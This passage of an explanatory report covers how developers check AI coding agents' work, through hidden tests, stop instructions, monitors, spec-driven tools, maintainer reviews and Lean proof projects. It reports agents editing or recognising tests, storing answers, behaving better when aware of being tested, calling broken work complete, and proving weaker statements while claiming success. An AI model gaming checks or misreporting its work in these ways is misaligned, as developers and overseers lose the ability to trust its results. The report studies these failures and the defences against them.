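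These rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because models may behave better when they recognize a test. For one of the tempting tasks, peralice added a sentence to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and the added sentence may have worked as a reminder of what was expected.

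cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, raises the same doubt about Anthropic's own audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a particular choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model would have behaved otherwise.

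### Hiding the tests, or locking them

Hiding the tests from the agent is the most direct countermeasure. When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, agents almost never passed them, but they also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Performance also suffered in the table experiment, a larger job, where agents without tests missed dozens of behaviours that agents with tests got right.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the ordinary performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated that way. Agents could still write code that recognised the tests. A developer loses little by locking the tests, but still needs some other check to catch such code.

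The most practical arrangement is probably to show the agent some tests and hide others, as SpecBench does. An agent can still fit its program to the visible tests, but the developer can find out by running the hidden ones. In the compiler run, hidden tests would have exposed the stored answers immediately.

### Showing tests of combinations

A developer who finds that features fail when used together might add tests of such combinations to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

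They conclude that such tests help an agent that could have combined the features but had no reason to, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to build. The gap between the visible and hidden test scores is also an awkward measure for this purpose, because harder visible tests can reduce it by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better. Zhao and colleagues found that some programs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. For a developer, the share of hidden tests passed matters more than the gap.

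### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Instructions affected cheating more on short contest problems than on real software. Zhong and colleagues wrote four versions, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible when a test contradicted the specification. The strictest told them to look for such tests, stop if they found one, and explain the fault. On contest problems with conflicting tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. With the strictest version, o3 still cheated on 33%, down from over 85%. On software repairs, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The wording did not clearly affect success on the unaltered contest problems.

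The warning in the table experiment may have helped Claude, which bypassed parts of the library in two of its three runs without the warning and none of its three runs with it. GPT-5.5 bypassed parts of the library in both of the runs in which it had the warning and used the tests. The instructions also differed in other ways, and there were too few runs to be sure.

An agent that has to keep submitting until it passes has no honest way to finish an impossible task. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing repeated submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, but it raised cheating on contradictory repairs from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could use to end the task and ask for a person. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a small loss on ordinary tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1's cheating changed much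 less.

This is easy to add to a specification. Next to the acceptance criteria, a person can write that the agent should stop and report any test that it believes is wrong or that it cannot pass honestly, and that such a report is an acceptable result. The person then has to read the reports, some of which will be mistaken.

### Checking how the agent worked

Asking an agent to check its own conduct has given unreliable results. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint, three models from 2025 spent 100 rounds revising programs to raise their scores on a public measure. The researchers counted a result as hacking if the public score improved but the score on a more realistic private measure did not. In some versions of the experiment, the model periodically reviewed its own work for signs of exploiting the public measure.

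| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking on graphics-chip code | Hacking on scheduling and packing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of rounds, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of rounds, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of rounds, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of the apparent benefit of reviewing 15% of rounds may be chance, because no plausible reason explains why 15% should work when 10% and 20% do not. Reviewing every improvement had opposite effects on the two kinds of task.

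A second model can read the record of the agent's work instead. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 look for cheating in runs that had passed contradictory tests. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on software repairs, where a plausible explanation could mislead them. Opus 4 did not flag the cheating that was excused as compatibility with older programs.

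A second model can also test the finished program. The Qwen Team had a model choose the best of up to four programs written for the same specification, and compared its choice with the results of existing tests. At first the model often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in programs that would not start, and it sometimes repaired a program before judging it. Once its instructions required it to run the code, it chose correctly 57.9% of the time. Further instructions to test the whole program, leave the code alone and read only what it needed raised this to 67.4%. A longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%, so detailed instructions can hinder a tester as well.

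The companies that make models can also train them to avoid shortcuts. While training a version of Qwen-Turbo on software repairs, the Qwen Team used a monitor to detect suspicious steps, mainly attempts to find the published solution, and reduced the model's reward when the monitor flagged one. The team added patterns to the monitor as the model found new shortcuts. Across three sets of repairs, passes that used shortcuts fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to identify clean passes, so any pass that used a shortcut the monitor missed would have been counted as clean.

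An ordinary test report would show the clean and shortcut passes combined. That combined pass rate fell from 68.8% without the monitor to 61.1% with it, so someone comparing the two models by test results alone would have chosen the one that cheated more.

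## Studies of spec-driven projects and of accepted agent code

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what the agent would see and how to score its work. In ordinary projects, developers make both decisions, and someone has to use and maintain the resulting code. Studies of these projects can show which parts of outcome-first planning developers keep using, and how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. They are weaker evidence about causes, because the developers chose their own methods.

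### Three tools and their documents

In spec-driven development, an agent builds from a written specification that people have reviewed. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes trying three tools for it: Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit, and Tessl, which was then in private testing.

Kiro takes a developer through three documents. The first lists requirements as user stories, short statements of what some kind of user wants and why. Each story has acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then", such as this one for the shop's discount codes: "Given a £120 order, when the customer enters a valid 10% code, then the total is £108." The second document describes the design, and the third lists tasks, each labelled with the numbers of the requirements it serves.

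Spec Kit starts with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change in the project. For each change, the developer runs commands that make the agent write a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, puts the acceptance criteria in the specification, before anyone chooses a technology.

Tessl generates code directly from a specification. In the version Böckeler tried, each specification produced one code file. The specification listed the functions that other parts of the program could call, and its tags apparently specified which tests Tessl should generate.

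Like backward design, all three tools define the result and at least some of the evidence before the work begins. They are less strict about who checks the evidence. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of several such tools in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. Kiro asks the developer to approve each document before moving on, but tests derived from the requirements are optional. In Spec Kit, the developer starts every step, and the finished code is checked against the specification only on request. Neither workflow, as they and Böckeler describe it, includes anything like the two-question test.

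Böckeler's experience suggests that people can follow this order and still end up with poor evidence. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully" without identifying any. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed the code. It also wrote notes on existing parts of the program, and the agent treated the notes as a request and built those parts again. These were one person's trials of early versions, and the tools have changed since.

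### How long a specification lasts

Böckeler distinguishes three ways of treating a specification after the agent has built the feature. Suppose a shop's discount codes are all percentages, and a year later the shop decides to offer codes worth a fixed £5.

- A spec-first team wrote a specification for the original feature, then deleted it or stopped updating it. A developer writes a new one for the £5 codes.
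- A spec-anchored team kept the original up to date. The developer changes it together with the code.
- A spec-as-source team edits only the specification, and a tool generates the code again.

The choice matters most for invariants. The original specification said that no discount code may take the total below zero. A percentage discount is unlikely to do that, but a £5 code on a £4 order could. A spec-first team will catch this only if somebody remembers the rule or an old test covers it.

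Spec-as-source depends on a generator that people can trust. Piskala points to the car industry, where engineers draw control systems as models and generate certified code that nobody edits by hand. Language models are less predictable than those generators. Böckeler generated code several times from the same Tessl specification and got different results, so she had to keep making the specification more precise.

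Microsoft advises teams to keep specifications synchronised with code and tests, the spec-anchored approach. Böckeler thought Kiro and Spec Kit were really spec-first. Agarwal and colleagues report that by 2026 Kiro's documentation described a specification that developers keep current for each feature, while Spec Kit's documentation left the choice to the team.

### What developers do with the advice

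Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, wanted to know how far practice matches such advice. They used three sources:

- 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant;
- interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool;
- 36,890 specification files from 266 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The researchers treated the toolmakers' accounts as the official advice and looked for where the 13 other interviewees departed from it. Of about 85,000 projects that contained specifications, they kept the 266 with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), an open licence and at least ten recorded changes to their specifications. A language model classified 1,000 of the files and had to quote the text behind every label.

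Nearly four-fifths of the files come from one tool, OpenSpec. The selection also leaves out projects that tried spec-driven development and gave up, and there may be many of them. Among projects that used a known tool and had enough stars, about 30% had recorded at most one change to their specifications.

OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to state what the program must do and to leave how to build it for another document. Six of the eight toolmakers followed this rule, but 11 of the 13 users did not, at least for difficult tasks. In the public projects, an estimated 77.6% of specifications contained some implementation detail, and in 58.2% it filled a section or more.

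The users had reasons for this. One user included the error codes of services that the program had to work with, because an agent could not have guessed them. These codes are the kind of task-specific information that helped most in the experiments on specifications, even though they look like technical detail. Agarwal and colleagues expect detailed specifications to go out of date sooner, because the names of files and functions change whenever someone reorganises the code, but they did not measure this.

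Upkeep also varied. Most toolmakers kept a current specification. Some users did too, while others accumulated a record of past changes or threw specifications away. In the public projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded change, the one that created them. This figure is a poor measure of neglect because about half of all the files are OpenSpec's archived records of finished changes, which developers have little reason to edit. The researchers' data also omit a file's history from before it moved to the archive. A fairer figure comes from OpenSpec's current descriptions of features, 47% of which had only one recorded change. Even those may be accurate if the features have not changed.

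Interviewees described two ways that code can end up different from its specification. The agent may depart from the specification, for example by making login sessions expire after 60 minutes when the specification requires 30. Or somebody may later decide on 60 minutes and change only the code, which leaves the specification out of date. An automatic comparison finds the same mismatch in both cases, so a person still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

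Agents drafted nearly all the interviewees' specifications and wrote most of the tests that checked the code. Seven interviewees read specifications in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the reviewing mainly to other agents. In the public projects, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to lines of a specification. Teams may discuss specifications in places the researchers could not see.

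Of the eleven interviewees who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, only two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Human effort may therefore be best spent on criteria and tests, but these eleven did not necessarily produce better software. They may have had easier projects or been overconfident.

### Whether specifications improve the code

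Of the 21 interviewees, 18 said that specifications made agents' work more reliable, but the models improved over the same period, and the interviewees couldn't separate the two effects. One team compared spec-driven work with direct prompting and reported on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The team said that spec-driven work typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for, and took about twice as long.

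Comparing tasks that had specifications with tasks that did not would be misleading, because developers mostly wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small bugs and emergencies. Comparing whole teams has a similar problem, since a team that writes specifications may also have more experienced staff, stricter reviews or a better understanding of its product.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of a specification comes from working out what one wants before handing over the task. They propose an experiment with three conditions: a person writes a specification and gives it to the agent, writes one but withholds it, or doesn't write one. If withholding the specification made little difference, the value would come from writing it, which would still help the person write better prompts afterwards. Garg's experiment is consistent with this, since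 models that reasoned first on easy tasks got much of the apparent gain from specifying first. However, the experiment didn't test specifications written by people.

Dhuri cites a synthesis of evidence that is no more conclusive. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 44 sources and graded their findings by how well other studies support them. Several independent studies support the claims that AI speeds up programming and that unreviewed AI code often has security faults, but the most striking claims for specifications rest on one case study each.

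In one of these, written security rules cut the number of security defects in a banking application by 73%. Dhuri reports a fall from 11 defects to 3, in one project with one developer and one model. In the other, one engineer at a large Brazilian financial institution worked with four agents and delivered in half the time a project planned for a team of four. The case study found that the engineer's knowledge of the institution and the quality of the specifications limited the work more than the model did, so an engineer new to the institution might not have managed it.

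Alenezi argues that what matters is whether people control the work through specifications and reviews, not whether they use AI. One controlled experiment with 151 participants seems to count against the warnings about AI code, because it found no general disadvantage when other developers later modified code written with AI help. Alenezi attributes this result to the participants working under ordinary professional review. That is plausible, but Alenezi accepts that nobody has tested it and calls for experiments that vary reviews and specifications directly.

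Dhuri reports that in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of developers said their main frustration with AI tools was solutions that are almost right. Such code can easily pass its tests.

### Patches that pass but behave differently

SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software issues used in several of the earlier experiments, accepts a patch (a set of changes to the code) if it passes selected tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 accepted patches from three AI tools in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

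The benchmark leaves out some of the projects' tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed at least one of these that the developers' own repair passed. A small language model then wrote new tests designed to pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' repair, or the reverse. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

One such patch was for a mathematics library that does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, the library rejected valid points too. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The library then accepted valid points and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

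A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, even with access to the developers' repair, the tests and the issue. They call the benchmark's issue descriptions under-specified, which probably explains many of the undecided cases. More tests would not settle those cases, because nobody had stated which behaviour was right. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by about six percentage points.

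Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported issue but broke something else. Among the 77, an unnecessary extra change caused the difference in 27% of cases, and a missing change caused it in only 5%. These results suggest that acceptance criteria for a repair should also cover what must stay the same.

### Whether maintainers would accept them

A correct patch can also be unwelcome. In open-source projects, contributors submit patches as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had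 written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

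Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. A different maintainer might have accepted those patches, and an agent that knew the conventions might have followed them. But the maintainers also rejected patches for breaking other code or not solving the problem, failures the tests should have caught. The newer Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a larger share of its failures were only about quality.

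METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them not to ask for the new tests they would normally require, which favoured the agents.

The opposite mistake, in which the tests reject valid work, seems to have been rare. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work rejected on only one issue. OpenAI warns that this does happen, because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution.

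A newer benchmark scores code against the maintainers' standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to set the criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met them on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Cognition picked those tasks for their difficulty, so this is not a typical acceptance rate. Stronger models have also appeared since.

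### After the code is accepted

Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of code quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of rejected agent pull requests in which the main reasons for rejection included failing tests, but also unfinished reviews and duplication of other work, neither of which shows that the code was bad.

Acceptance also does not show that the code was good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make programs faster. When the researchers timed the programs, 18 of the changes had made the program faster, but nine had made no significant difference or slowed it down. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests fail the first part of the two-question test. Timing the program before and after the change would have been better evidence.

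Weak tests seem to be common in agents' pull requests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) analysed 86,156 test-file changes by five agents and found that 80.2% had weak signs of a check on the result or none. The method relies on text patterns, and some of the changes may only have prepared data for a test elsewhere. The result still resembles the finding that agents repairing SWE-bench issues wrote more print statements than assertions.

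Faults also turn up after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes. People may give agents different tasks, or look harder for mistakes in their code, so the difference does not necessarily come from worse programming. Almost nothing visible at merging distinguished the pull requests that later needed a fix.

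### Judging the whole deliverable

A patch is usually a small part of what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

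These figures are far below agents' scores on tests they can see. But the index includes many kinds of work besides programming and compares agents with professionals, so the gap does not measure how much passing work is bad. A deliverable can also be worse than a professional's and still save the client time.

A judge who tries to use the finished work can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the missing library in the web page table experiment. Because the judge doesn't need a complete list of requirements in advance, this kind of judgment also suits results that people recognise only when they see them.

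Human review is expensive, though. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, and they covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which pull requests rose by 98% and review times by 91%, while the amount of finished software stayed flat. An agent can run a test hundreds of times as it works, but it would have to wait for a person to review each attempt.

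People are also inconsistent. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some results are also hard to see by reading code. The maintainers who merged the nine ineffective performance changes presumably believed they worked, but a timed run would have shown otherwise.

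## Case reports of projects built against a finished check

Human reviewers are slow and inconsistent, and tests cover only some cases. A formal proof largely avoids both problems because mathematicians can write the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. In 2026 two companies gave agents very large formal proof projects. Before the agents began, people knew which theorem they wanted and how a computer would check the proof, so the first two stages of backward design were nearly complete.

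### How a proof can pass and miss the point

In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. A writer can fill gaps in an unfinished proof with the placeholder "sorry". A finished proof contains no placeholders and relies only on a few standard axioms.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Testing a billion combinations would leave infinitely many untested, whereas a proof covers them all. An agent therefore can't pass by fitting its work to a few examples, though it can still prove the wrong statement.

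Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. His Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove, as in the last two rows of this table.

| Statement, for every n ≥ 3 | Compared with Fermat's theorem | Can an agent prove it? |
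|---|---|---|
| For all positive a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | The same | Yes, with enormous effort |
| For all a, b and c, including 0, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | Stronger, and false | No |
| For some positive a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ | Far weaker | Yes, in a line, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1 |
| For all positive a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, assuming the hardest step of the known proof | Weaker | Yes, but the hardest step remains unproved |

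The second row fails the second of Wiggins's two questions, because even good work could not pass. That mistake shows up when agents try to prove the statement and can't. The last two rows fail the first question. They are more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof, so the mistake goes unnoticed until somebody reads the statement.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work formalizing a simplified version of his argument in Lean. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. After 11 days the agents had a complete proof, with 29,511 theorems and about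 13 million lines of code.

The project was hard to run even with a perfect check. Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the ones directly below it and leaving those for other agents to prove.

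A false statement low in the graph could not make the final theorem wrong, because no agent could prove it. But it could waste a lot of work, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement in review, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Any false statement that the final theorem needed would have stopped the project, whereas faults that a code review misses can stay hidden for months.

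When the platform marked Fermat's theorem as proved, an agent told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately, so nobody had yet checked the whole proof. The agents in the web page table experiment were much less careful and called unusable libraries complete.

The team then checked the proof in four ways:

- It recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform.
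- It built them as a single project, set up to fail if the final theorem depended on a placeholder or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
- It ran an outside tool called comparator, which confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file.
- It ran nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel, which also accepted everything.

The second kernel is useful because a checker can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a bug in Lean to make a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, appear as checked. A bug in one kernel would not get a bad proof past both unless they shared it.

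Buzzard tried to compile the proof himself and ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

Readers can know what the agents proved without reading the 13 million lines. The final statement uses only positive whole numbers, powers and addition. Lean's community library, Mathlib, already defines these, and human experts have checked the definitions. The agents wrote their own definitions of many advanced objects, but the final statement doesn't use them, so an unusual or overly narrow definition wouldn't change what the theorem means.

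### What the Fermat check left out

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude's reply, which Anthropic quotes, lists many faults. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. The agents also proved restricted versions of several famous theorems, just strong enough for this argument, so other mathematicians can't cite them as the general results.

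None of these faults makes the proof less correct. They resemble the reasons software maintainers gave METR for rejecting patches that had passed their tests. The kernel checks only whether the reasoning is valid, not whether the code is readable, general or easy to maintain, so the agents had little reason to work on those qualities.

How much this matters depends on what people wanted. If they wanted certainty about Fermat's theorem, the check covered almost everything they needed. But mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, so much of a Lean version's value lies in what others can build on it. Buzzard leads a human project to formalise the theorem, funded until 2029, in which people review every change and move general results into Mathlib as they go. He is more positive than Claude about whether others can build on the AI-written version. He told Anthropic that the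 run shows such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". The agents did build thousands of results on one another, but that doesn't establish that people can reuse them in new work.

Anthropic said it wanted to find out whether Claude could make progress on the problem, and the condition of the code hardly matters for that purpose. A team that wanted a library would also have needed another kind of evidence, such as a trial in which other mathematicians use the results to prove something new.

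### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a larger project whose statement was much harder to check. It concerns groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing one after another gives another of the 24, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. All but 26 of them belong to infinite families, and those 26 are called sporadic groups.

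The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The agents soon ran into the problem in the last row of the table. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, compares it to a request for proof that a heavy lorry can cross a bridge safely. The agent adds the condition that the piers are strong enough, then proves that the lorry can cross. The reasoning is valid and Lean accepts it, but nobody has shown that the piers are strong. This happened repeatedly in the early days, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions.

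A check on the final theorem would eventually have exposed the missing pieces, since somebody would still have had to prove them. In the intermediate tasks, however, an agent could report success on an easier statement than the one the project needed. A related problem appeared on 13 October, when dozens of agents wrote code all day but together completed only one of the project's intermediate goals. According to 机器之心, the agents could keep producing new proofs but could not easily judge how much closer these brought them to the goal. Axiom divided the remaining work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result they needed. That requirement is a form of stage 2 evidence for each part of the plan.

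The strict check also found faults in the human proof. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the agents had to depart from the published arguments. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The argument relied on a certain operation on the groups in one family always producing groups in the same family, but the agents found a counterexample. The theorem was still true, but its proof needed a different argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, an accompanying paper by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the alternative. In backward design terms, the published proof was a stage 3 plan that experts had trusted for almost 40 years, and precise evidence showed where it did not work.

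### Who checked the definitions?

The classification has to define every group on its list, whereas Fermat's theorem needs no new definitions. Mathlib does not yet contain most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement takes them from a separate library, Tau Ceti. According to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, AI systems write everything in this library, and people direct and review the plans. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that affect the statement's meaning. In November 2026 he wrote that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to 机器之心, Axiom's repository lists its review status as the team's own assessment.

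Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument sounds circular but has some force. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it.

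The argument protects against a list that is too short, but less so against one that is too long. According to 机器之心, the final statement is that every finite simple group matches a group on the list. An extra group on the list would make this easier to prove, and a definition loose enough to include any simple group would make it trivial.

A developer of such a library could test the definitions by asking agents to prove known facts about each group, such as its number of elements, since a wrongly defined group would probably fail. The agents did prove one such fact, that the Monster is simple. A human would still need to read the definitions, but these proofs would show the reader where to look. More advanced theorems will probably increase the need for human readers. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than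 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

### When the code proves something else

A reader can also mistake a correct proof of one theorem for a proof of another. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean would catch. But Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

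One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 instead of the conjecture, though Buzzard considers that an impressive result too. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the work was finished. In about one in eight of the papers labelled "with Lean code", a computer had not checked the headline claim.

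Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. According to its notice, Lean has checked the proofs without placeholders, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers. A coding agent's report could make the same distinction by listing which requirements the tests cover and which nobody has checked.

Speed may make this kind of checking harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics in Lean, but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

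### From theorems to programs

Lean can also be used to prove things about software. In one project, an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte gives back the original, at every compression level.

This is an invariant in the strict sense, and no set of tests could establish it for every file. Taken alone, though, it fails the first of Wiggins's questions, because two programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy it and compress nothing. The test suite helps to rule that out, since such programs would fail any test that compared their output with real compressed files. Neither the proof nor the tests directly cover everything a user might want, such as speed.

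The same would apply to the shop's discount codes. An agent could prove that no code ever takes the total below zero, but that would also be true of a program that ignored every code, so the shop still needs the example of the £120 order that becomes £108.

Most programs, including the C compiler that Zhao and colleagues tested for comparison, have tests but no proof. That compiler failed mostly by accepting invalid programs. Developers can collect thousands of working programs to test a compiler with, and easily forget to test it on broken ones. A theorem about every program avoids this gap, provided that it covers both valid and invalid programs.

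Proofs and tests also need different protection. Seeing a theorem doesn't give an agent the kind of shortcut that seeing tests does, because the agent can satisfy a sound checker only by proving the theorem. The Fermat agents could therefore see the whole goal from the start without harm. The team still had to prevent changes to the goal, so it compared the final statement with a reference file outside the proof.

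### How far the cases carry over

The check captured most of the desired result for Fermat's theorem, which is a single fact in familiar terms. It captured somewhat less for the classification, whose meaning depends on thousands of lines that few people have read. For zlib, the theorem covered one important property, and the rest was left to tests. People have to decide more of the specification themselves as projects move from mathematics to ordinary software, and a computer can check less of it.

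Both large proofs also had advantages that most software projects lack. Mathematicians had agreed on what the theorems said long before the agents started, a free program could check any attempted proof, and published human proofs supplied most of the plan. These cases therefore don't show how much the agents benefited from starting with a clear result and a strong check, and how much from already having a route that works.

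Companies also choose which projects to write up. Anthropic and Axiom sell or promote the systems they describe, and Claude itself chose most of the excerpts in the Fermat timeline. Outsiders can download and check the proofs, but they have to take the companies' word for how independently the agents worked. Anthropic mentioned its failed attempts only because a later one succeeded. A team whose agents never finished would have had little to announce, so nobody can calculate from these reports how often a project with a finished check succeeds.
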